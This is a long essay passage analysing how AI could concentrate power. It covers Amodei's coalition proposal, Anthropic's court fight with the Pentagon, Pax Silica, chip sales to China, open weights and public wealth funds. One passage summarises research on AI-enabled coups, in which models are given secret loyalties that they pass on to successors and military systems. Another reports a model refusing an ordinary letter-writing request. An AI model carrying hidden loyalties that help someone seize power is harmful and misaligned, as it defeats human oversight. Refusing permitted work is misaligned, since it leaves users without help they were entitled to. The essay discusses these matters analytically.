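A coalition of democracies could also fail from within. Its smaller members would have to trust the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, and citizens of every member country would have to trust their own government with very powerful AI. The coalition's lead protects democracy only if members share control of the technology and no government uses it against its own people. If members don't share control, one dominant state holds the lead, or a small group of people does if courts and voters can also no longer hold that state's leaders accountable.

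In either case the world would still be unipolar in Amodei's sense, even as power inside the coalition moved to Washington or to a few offices there.

### Amodei's limits on democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democratic governments second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might use AI to seize power. He considers how much AI each has, how much political power it starts with and whether it has a record of repression. Undemocratic countries with large data centres worry him less because they could seize the centres and run the models inside but could not train better ones. AI companies, last on his list, have the expertise, the computers and daily contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

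Amodei wants to arm democracies with AI anyway, because he sees no other way to defeat autocracies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. Laws and customs normally stop a democracy's army and spies from turning on its citizens. Amodei thinks AI could get around these safeguards because it takes so few people to operate, and he says some of the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

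His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda always illegitimate. He thinks fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have proper uses in defence, so he asks for extreme care instead of a ban. He doubts that existing law is enough to prevent even mass surveillance. He argues that the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the Constitution, and that AI could turn the recordings into a picture of most citizens' loyalties.

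The limit on surveillance protects each government's own citizens. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, which for the American government could include surveillance of Germans. Germany's own safeguards would not restrain the American government, so the members with the weakest AI would be the most exposed to surveillance by their allies.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes writing the limits into law. He would ban autonomous weapons at home and restrict the purchase of personal data. He would also make autonomous weapons, and any system that coordinates them, subject to court orders and legislation. Judges or a legal panel could hold an off switch, and developers could train the systems to look for legitimate authority and respond to it.

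Each method has an obvious weakness. An off switch works only if the people running the weapons cannot disconnect it. A weapon trained to obey legitimate authority would have to identify who held that authority after a disputed election.

Amodei doesn't think companies can safely have this power either. He mentions the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state. He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without oversight. Anthropic has an independent trust meant to hold it to its mission, and he wants the industry to go further.

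### How few people a coup might need

Amodei's fear of having too few "fingers on the button" rests partly on arithmetic, because a would-be dictator who needs fewer people is less likely to meet a refusal. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop the plan. If the dictator needs 1,000 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. With 100 people it is 37%, and with ten it is 90%.

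In real plots, soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so their decisions are not independent, and a coup can succeed despite some refusals. But replacing most of the people with obedient machines would still remove most of the chances for someone to refuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this danger could arise. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI company could give models a secret loyalty, which the models then build into their successors and into military systems. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. The paper's proposed remedies include training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most dangerous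 capabilities.

This last remedy is awkward for a coalition trying to keep a lead. The coalition would want few people to have access to its best models, to protect them from Chinese spies, and the case for secrecy would grow as the lead became more valuable. But a model that few people can inspect is easier to misuse.

The argument is still theoretical, since nobody has overthrown a democracy with AI. Past experience is somewhat reassuring for rich countries. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. But every government in their data depended on human soldiers and officials. Elected leaders can also gradually weaken courts and the press without a coup, as they have in Hungary.

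### The dispute with the Pentagon

When Amodei published his limits in January 2026, he was already negotiating over two of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the armed forces use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

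On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk and stop the government and its partners from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman said it had no interest in the two banned uses, mass domestic surveillance and deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The two sides disagreed about who should decide. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that a company may decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

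This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and Amodei himself lists AI companies among the threats. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that the military makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. He refused the two uses because he thought today's AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and because surveillance law was out of date. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law would still allow a great deal of surveillance.

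On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that officials had kept pursuing a contract with the company right after calling it a danger, and were still discussing work on its Mythos model. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin said the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

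On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018. The ruling let the government keep removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority held that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary.

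Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the two bans by technical means. The appeals court answered that Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. These points can both be true, because a developer may have no control over a model it has delivered but still decide how the next one behaves.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). If she is right, the ruling weakens every company's limits.

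On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing seems likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

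The dispute shows that a company's contract is a weak safeguard. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon could buy AI from them without the two bans, whatever the courts decided about Anthropic. A law would bind the government whichever model it bought. That is a good reason for Amodei to ask Congress for one, but his proposal depends on politicians limiting the power of a government they may belong to.

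### Washington's power over the best models

The US government also showed that it could cut off access to a model worldwide. After the Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June 2026, every customer lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days. A Japanese hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it because of a US decision in which Japan had no vote.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licence requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the result was in practice a licensing system.

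Government control over releases can be compatible with democracy. In the same week as the Commerce Department's order, Amodei proposed letting governments block dangerous models. He wanted independent testing for four specific risks before any block, and protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Without published rules, neither companies nor allies can tell whether officials are responding to a real danger or putting pressure on someone. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing arrangement.

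The coalition's main problem is that each member would formally keep full authority over its own affairs but would depend on American officials for its best AI. Amodei's plan includes no rules on advance notice, appeals or a guaranteed minimum of service for members. Such rules would cost much less than building a frontier model in every country, though a government in a real emergency might ignore them.

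### The coalition that already exists

The United States has been building its own coalition since December 2025. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, aims to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips. Its seven founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories.

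Many of the newer members are democracies. By June they included Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The European Union also joined, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

But countries don't have to be democracies to join. Qatar became the eighth country to sign in January 2026, MeriTalk reported. It is a hereditary monarchy whose sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Kazakhstan, another authoritarian state, also joined. Both have energy or minerals, so they make sense as supply-chain partners, but Amodei's test on repression would probably exclude them.

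| | Amodei's June 2026 proposal | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Mostly democracies, but also Qatar and Kazakhstan |
| **AI repression** | Members must reject it and adopt safeguards | No test strict enough to exclude either country |
| **Chips for China** | Members deny them | The United States has allowed some sales |
| **Regulation** | Compatible safety rules | A related statement favours growth over strict rules |
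| **Main work** | Security, shared benefits and mutual defence | Supply chains and investment |

The two also differ over regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate statement in June, committing them to growth-friendly policies over strict rules. According to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". He called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". Avoiding bureaucracy makes it quick to set up, but members could need some to inspect one another or settle disputes over access.

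The benefits are small so far. The United States promised Panama $50 million for a system to check AI-related cargo. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in December 2026 alongside a proposed $250 million fund, and questions where the money would come from. These sums are far smaller than the benefits of AI that Amodei hopes will eventually persuade even adversaries to join.

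### Selling chips to the rival

The United States loosened its chip controls in the same month it launched Pax Silica. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. If China bought all the chips the January rule allowed, at about $20,000 each, sales would total about $18 billion, of which the government would get $4.5 billion.

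Any group that withholds goods from a rival faces this problem. Every member benefits if the rival goes without, but each can make money by selling while the others hold back. In this case the United States, the strongest member, gave in first. The Netherlands had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China for years under American pressure, so the Dutch could reasonably ask why they should keep losing sales while Nvidia gained them.

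Selling chips may have been a bargaining move, and the administration promised tighter restrictions in November 2026. Allies still have difficulty planning around a policy that changes direction within a year. Anthropic's good scenario for 2028 depends on controls that last through several political shifts in Washington and possibly a change of president.

The administration has been stricter about its partners' loyalty. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that in August it drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. Kazakhstan had joined both. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), an American official said countries could not remain trusted partners in one group while taking part in the other, and China replied that forcing them to choose served nobody.

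Pax Silica therefore applies pressure similar to that in Amodei's plan, but without the plan's democratic conditions. The US government asks members to side with the United States, and an autocracy can do that without changing how it treats its people.

### What allies can do about dependence

European leaders want to rely less on foreign technology. In November 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty and planned seven large AI computing centres costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026).

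They have not turned away from the United States, however. The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while Anthropic's two best models were still switched off because of the American order. It presumably thought that being outside the American supply chain would be worse than depending on it.

Allies' leverage over the chip supply works more slowly than American leverage over models. American officials can order a company to cut off an ally's best AI model in a day. If allies stopped supplying new chipmaking machines, factories could keep running for some time on the machines they already have, so the American supply of chips might not fall until long afterward.

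Open-weight models offer some protection, since nobody in Washington can switch off a copy in a French data centre. A country that relied on them would give up some capability in return for independence. That may suit a tax office but be a poor choice for an agency defending power stations against the strongest hacking models.

Chinese models are the other alternative, and they carry a similar risk. ChinaTechNews reported that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to its models. A middle power can switch suppliers more easily than it can do without one. Joining both groups, as Kazakhstan did, is a sensible way to stay on good terms with each. If enough countries do the same, the world will have two leading AI powers and many states that belong fully to neither bloc.

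### Whether an imperfect democracy is still the safer leader

Amodei could accept this evidence and still argue that someone will lead in AI, and that a flawed democracy is safer than an autocracy. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, sued it, won in one court and kept selling Claude to other customers. Amodei has publicly argued that the American government needs limits, and a judge called the government's conduct illegal. A Chinese company that refused the army and published its reasons could expect much worse treatment. American voters can also regularly vote out their leaders.

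The comparison holds even if democracy is quite fragile. If a leading democracy had a 1% chance each year of becoming an autocracy, the chance of this happening within 30 years would be 26%. At 3% a year, it would be 60%. Both figures are frightening, but if the leading country were already an autocracy, people would live under autocracy from the start.

This is a strong argument for preferring American to Chinese dominance, but a weaker one for dominance itself. If a democracy fails while holding a lead that nobody can match, its new rulers inherit the lead, and other countries may be too weak to resist them. A large lead may also make failure more likely, because it gives ambitious leaders more to gain by seizing power.

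Sharing control inside the coalition would reduce this risk. If Japan, France and the United Kingdom could train models about as good as America's, they could resist an American government that had stopped answering to its voters. Amodei's proposal to share chips freely would help them, although he presents it as a way to strengthen the coalition against its enemies. In Anthropic's good scenario, every frontier company is in the United States, so allies would not have this protection.

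Later events could weaken the case for trusting an imperfect democracy. The full appeals court might let the government apply the supply chain label to any company that keeps limits the government dislikes. If Congress also failed to pass limits, the executive would face few restraints on military AI except its own reading of the law. Officials might start using AI to analyse purchased data on most Americans, or ignore a judge who told them to stop. The clearest warning abroad would be if Washington cut off an ally's access to American models during an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs.

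## Whether wide access to AI spreads power

Giving everyone capable AI is one remedy for the risk that whoever leads in AI will abuse the lead. Altman and Zuckerberg both expect this to keep power in many hands. Critics answer that "access is not power", in the words of Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future*, an analyst's reply to Meta's August 2026 essay. They argue that users would gain a service while the owners of the models and chips kept control.

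### What people gain from access

Zuckerberg begins with inventors who had no large institution behind them, such as the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop. He expects AI to give many more people the chance to succeed without such backing. A few people with good AI agents could run a sizeable company without a large staff, and a child whose parents cannot afford a tutor could have an excellent one.

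He also expects competitors to hold one another back. A business that alone had superintelligence would beat all the others, but it would lose that advantage if they had it too. Competition may also restrain the AI companies themselves. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* observed in early 2025 that competitors can often copy the best models quickly, which makes it harder for any one company to exploit its customers.

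Zuckerberg also argues in Meta's essay that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws. He adds that companies dealing with security incidents, including the AI model host Hugging Face, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities.

Access is already very wide. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

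### Access on the provider's terms

A company that runs a model for its customers can raise the price, close an account or change what the model will do. Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He promises agents that serve each person's goals, but Meta would still decide where the legal and safety boundaries lie.

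In his April 2026 principles, Altman openly allows for periods when OpenAI would give users less because it has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". A policy paper that OpenAI published the same month goes further. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the paper accepts that safety may require control over some systems. The paper proposes that participation in the economy should depend on useful, affordable AI and not on access to the most powerful models. If OpenAI followed this policy for long, the public would continue to use AI that is less powerful than the best models.

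The Decoder noted that Altman's principles contrast control by a few companies with power held by the people, but do not mention a market with many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain a central supplier and still call the result decentralised. Altman has since praised competition between companies. Competition protects customers who dislike one company's terms, but it would not help them if the government imposed the same terms on every company.

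### The same model with a thousand times the compute

Suppose everyone has the same model, but an ordinary person can run one copy and a large company can run 1,000. Both are looking for the same flaw in a bank's software. Each copy has a 0.1% chance of finding it on any given day, independently of the others. With n copies, the chance of finding it that day is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Who is looking | Copies | Chance of finding the flaw in a day | Average wait |
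|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 days |
| 100 people | 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 days |
| The company | 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 days |
| A million people | 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 1 day |

The company has a huge advantage over any one person but not over the public as a whole. If a million people all searched, they would almost certainly find the flaw on the first day. But people have other things to do, and if only one in 10,000 of them looked for this flaw, the company would usually find it before those 100 searchers did. Wide access therefore spreads power most when people can organise to work on the same problem.

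The example overstates how well both large groups would do, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Having several companies with different models, as Zuckerberg wants, would help.

Extra compute may also help much less in other kinds of work. Suppose that in a lawsuit between evenly matched sides, each tenfold increase in one side's compute doubles its odds of winning. A landlord with 1,000 times as much compute as a tenant would then have odds of 8 to 1, or an 89% chance. That is still unfair, but the landlord could already hire more lawyers than the tenant, and a tenant who previously had no lawyer may be better off.

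So equal access helps most with tasks that need only a certain level of skill, such as learning mathematics or filling in a tax return. It helps much less in a contest won by whoever has the most copies of an AI. Amodei and Zuckerberg both rely on this advantage of having more copies when they discuss defence, Amodei against a rival country and Zuckerberg against criminals.

The real differences are far larger than a thousand to one. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Over the year, it used roughly half its computing power for research and training and half to serve its users. If that split still held in December, its billion users shared the equivalent of about 870,000 chips, or one for every 1,150 people. OpenAI had as much for its own research and training as all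 its users combined, or about a billion times the average user's share.

This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because users are not all online at once and businesses can pay for more. The users' share had also grown since 2024. But half is less than the large majority Zuckerberg thinks should go towards people's own goals.

Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use, so even companies that control leading models depend on other companies' data centres.

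Epoch AI finds that smaller companies can still rent a lot of AI compute that the leading developers don't use. But it thinks those developers may take a much larger share of AI compute within a few years.

### When people's work loses its value

Amodei thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing ordinary people. If AI did most of the work, people could keep their votes but lose much of their influence, while a few owners became rich enough to control government policy. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of American output. The same share in January 2026 would have been $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. He can imagine AI companies, chip makers and businesses built on AI being worth $30 trillion together, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. Free access to an AI assistant would do little to offset the power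 that comes with fortunes that large.

Zuckerberg expects people to keep working because compute will always be limited. If using a chip to invent medicines earns more than using it to do a company's accounts, it makes sense to leave the accounts to a person. Economists call this comparative advantage. Amodei replies that if AI becomes thousands of times more productive than people, even the small cost of dealing with a person could outweigh the benefit, and wages could be very low in any case.

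Which of them is right depends largely on the price of compute. Suppose AI can do an hour of an accountant's work with $2 of compute. An employer will not pay an equally good accountant much more than $2 for that hour, so cheap AI for everyone makes it hard to earn a good living from work that AI can do. If demand from inventors raises the price of the same compute to $50, the accountant can charge up to $50. Zuckerberg's argument therefore works best when compute is expensive, yet he promises to sell it at the lowest possible price, and Altman expects intelligence to cost little more than electricity.

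Some jobs would survive because customers want to deal with a person. Altman thinks people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. Amodei is less sure and points out that many people already find it easier to discuss their problems with AI than with a therapist.

People might also lose power without anyone taking it from them. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi asks how spreading power would avoid "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand more and more decisions to AI. For example, a shopkeeper who checks everything her AI agent does may lose customers to one who lets his agent act alone. The pressure on her to stop checking is greater if every shop has an agent. If she gave in, she would still own the shop but make few of the decisions about it.

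Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, accused Meta of choosing "human replacement and disempowerment". Fortune (2026) reported that he wants governments to pause advanced AI and favour tools that people can control. Unlike the complaint about ownership, his objection would still apply if everyone owned an equal share of the chips.

### Keeping the strongest models from attackers

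Wide access also gives AI to people who want to do harm. If one user in a million wanted to kill large numbers of people, a service with a billion users would have about a thousand such users.

Amodei worries most about biology, because a disease spreads by itself while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment quickly for huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful that defenders can keep up with attackers in computer security. Zuckerberg answers that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change his approach if harmful cases appeared. Waiting for such cases might be reasonable if the first one were small, but the first engineered pandemic might be large.

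In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, its best model for finding software flaws. It gave access to the launch partners in its Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after important software. Within about two months, they had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

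In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had this one.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay. AI now finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them, so releasing the model to everyone at once would help attackers exploit the unrepaired ones. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to prepare.

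These are good reasons for a head start, but someone still had to choose who got it, and a small hospital's software supplier had no say in that choice. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Billions of people use their software, so giving them the model first protected a lot of people. It also gave some of the world's most powerful companies early use of the most powerful model.

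The restriction on the general public did not last long. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody, to its knowledge, had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a wider release. By 12 June, when the government's export order arrived, it was already selling Fable 5, a version with safeguards. It has kept the two versions since. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but safeguards limit what Fable will do in areas such as hacking and biology. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Most users therefore lose very little, and vetted researchers and security teams can apply for access to the restricted capabilities.

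OpenAI has also restricted some models. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers, a release Neowin contrasted with Anthropic's short list of partners. A month later, it limited the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to people defending critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted the government's request for limits on GPT-5.6 but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users". The companies disagree mainly about how long a head start should last and who should get it.

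### Open weights, the access nobody can take back

Publishing a model's weights is the best answer to the objection that a developer can withdraw access. A clinic that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or is ordered by the US government to cut off access. The clinic can also keep patients' records on its own machines. Researchers can examine the model and retrain it for a language the developer ignored.

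The clinic still can't train the next model, and it needs chips to run this one. Those with the most hardware also gain the most from open release. A university department might run one copy of a model, while a cloud company could download the same file and run a million.

Open models are also somewhat weaker than the best closed models. Since January 2026, the average gap has been comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

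The case against open weights rests on their permanence, which is also why they are valuable. A developer cannot watch for suspicious requests, repair a fault or restore removed safeguards in copies it does not control. OpenAI's policy paper proposes "model-containment playbooks", similar to emergency plans for cyberattacks, for dangerous models whose weights are already public (The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*). Websites could take such a model down and cloud companies could refuse to run it, but private copies would remain.

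Developers might give people most of the benefit with less of the risk by publishing a model only after defenders have spent some months working with an equally good one. The present gap of about four months already has a little of this effect, though nobody planned it. Four months could be long enough to repair much of the world's important software, but it is almost certainly too short to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone. The case for keeping some biological abilities out of open models is therefore much stronger than the case against open models in general.

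### A share of the companies or of their income

In the same paper, OpenAI concedes part of the critics' case, warning that "economic gains [might] concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI" even as more people use the technology. It therefore proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to every citizen. It also suggests higher taxes on large capital gains and taxes related to automated labour.

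The paper leaves open who would pay for the fund. Altman has elsewhere suggested that companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, as Gardels notes. If the levy covered all of the $30 trillion in Amodei's forecast, the first year's shares would be worth $750 billion, or about $2,200 for each American. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 22% of the companies after ten years and about half after 28.

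Such a fund could distribute control as well as gains if its shares carried votes. Citizens, or more likely officials acting for them, would gradually become the companies' largest shareholders. But this would give the government more power over AI, which is a problem for anyone who shares Zuckerberg's fear of tyranny. Shares without votes would avoid that problem, but they would leave control of the companies with those who have it now.

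Waiting for the companies to go public is a poor substitute. Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse* points out that Google was worth $23 billion when it went public in 2004 and about $4 trillion in 2026, so public shareholders owned it for nearly all of that growth. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to be worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars to give new shareholders a similar return. Even then, most people would gain little, because the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares.

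Amodei prefers taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies. He also suggests that rich companies might keep paying employees whose work no longer has economic value. He and Anthropic's other founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is generous, but recipients would depend on the donors' choices about where the money goes.

Governments could also share out compute. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. A university could train its own models on a cluster like this, which would give it more control than any subscription could. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. The bill also contained safety rules, so the lobbying doesn't show that OpenAI opposed public compute.

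### Sharing before or after a lead

Amodei and the advocates of wide access agree on much of this. He says he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies have gained, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. He wants to tax the winners and share the gains with poor countries, and his company sells its models to the public. Like Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg want the United States and its allies to lead.

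Amodei puts the coalition's lead first, while Altman, in his 2025 essay, puts solving alignment first. Zuckerberg sees distribution as the way to win the lead, because he thinks the country whose systems people use will spread its values. If he is right, withholding AI from other countries would weaken the coalition, whereas in Amodei's view, distributing it too early would give away the advantage that makes the offer attractive.

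Meta's and Amodei's plans also differ in the conditions they set for access. For example, Meta would immediately offer a free agent to a nurse in a country whose government uses AI to watch its citizens, though the government could block it unless she had an open model on her own computer. Under Amodei's plan, her government would have to give up the surveillance before the country could join the coalition, and it is unclear what she would receive until then.

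## How far each company's situation explains the future it depicts

Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg each describe a future in which their company's way of doing business is good for the world. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Amodei wants a coalition of governments to decide who gets advanced chips and the benefits of AI. OpenAI and Meta offer AI to huge numbers of people for free, and Altman and Zuckerberg want everyone to have advanced AI.

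A company's situation may match the future it depicts because its interests shape its leader's vision, or because the leader held the beliefs first and built a company to suit them. The match may also come partly from the choice of texts, since a leader writing for customers will stress different things from one writing for senators.

If a company's interests shape its vision of the future, the vision should change soon after those interests do, and the company should rarely give up much money for it. If belief came first, the vision should be older than the business, and the company should keep it even when doing so loses money. If the vision depends mostly on the audience, the same person should tell different readers different things within a few months. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company. The most useful cases are those where a company would earn more by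 ignoring its leader's stated beliefs.

### What the companies sell

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vision** | Democracies lead and share the benefits on conditions | Everyone has capable AI and no company dominates | Everyone has a personal superintelligence and America leads |
| **Main revenue** | Businesses that use Claude | ChatGPT subscriptions and sales to businesses | Advertising |
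| **Government work** | Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, later in dispute | Pentagon agreement of the same size | Lets American agencies use its open models |
| **Foreign markets** | Refuses Chinese-owned customers | Does not sell in China, helps build data centres abroad | Worldwide, except where governments such as China's block its apps |
| **Investors** | Include state funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar | Include Microsoft and the same Abu Dhabi fund | Public shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes |
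| **Weights** | Private | Mostly private | Publishes models somewhat behind its best |

Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* that OpenAI's large consumer business is one area where it might appeal to investors more than Anthropic does. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising.

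These differences fit the companies' visions fairly well. A company that sells to banks and software firms loses little when governments keep AI from hostile states, while one that depends on its number of users wants as few limits as possible on who can have AI. Free assistants for billions of people would give Meta more people to advertise to.

Government contracts explain much less. Even if the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4% of its revenue at the February rate. Investors cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI differ either, because the two share an important one. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the Emirati national security adviser, owns stakes in both companies and in Elon Musk's xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

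Microsoft sells software to office workers and their employers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the kind of AI Suleyman describes, which assists people and stays under their control. The timing of his essay on humanist superintelligence also suits Microsoft. The company's contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing AGI by itself until the two companies changed the terms in late October 2025, and Suleyman published the essay less than two weeks later. But he had been writing about containing AI since 2023, before he joined Microsoft.

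Google's situation is harder to match to one vision. It has its own chips, a search business and a stake in Anthropic, so it could do well in many futures. Hassabis's proposed international laboratory and inspectors would limit what Google could do alone, so self-interest doesn't explain them well. But they would also limit its competitors, and he has not committed Google to taking part.

### When a company's interests changed

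Meta's policy on model weights closely followed its financial interests. In July 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta could afford to publish its models because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". By October 2026, Meta was selling access to its best model, Muse Wonder, and keeping the weights private. But money may not fully explain the change, because Zuckerberg had cited safety as a reason for caution about publishing models in July 2025, before Meta had such a model to sell.

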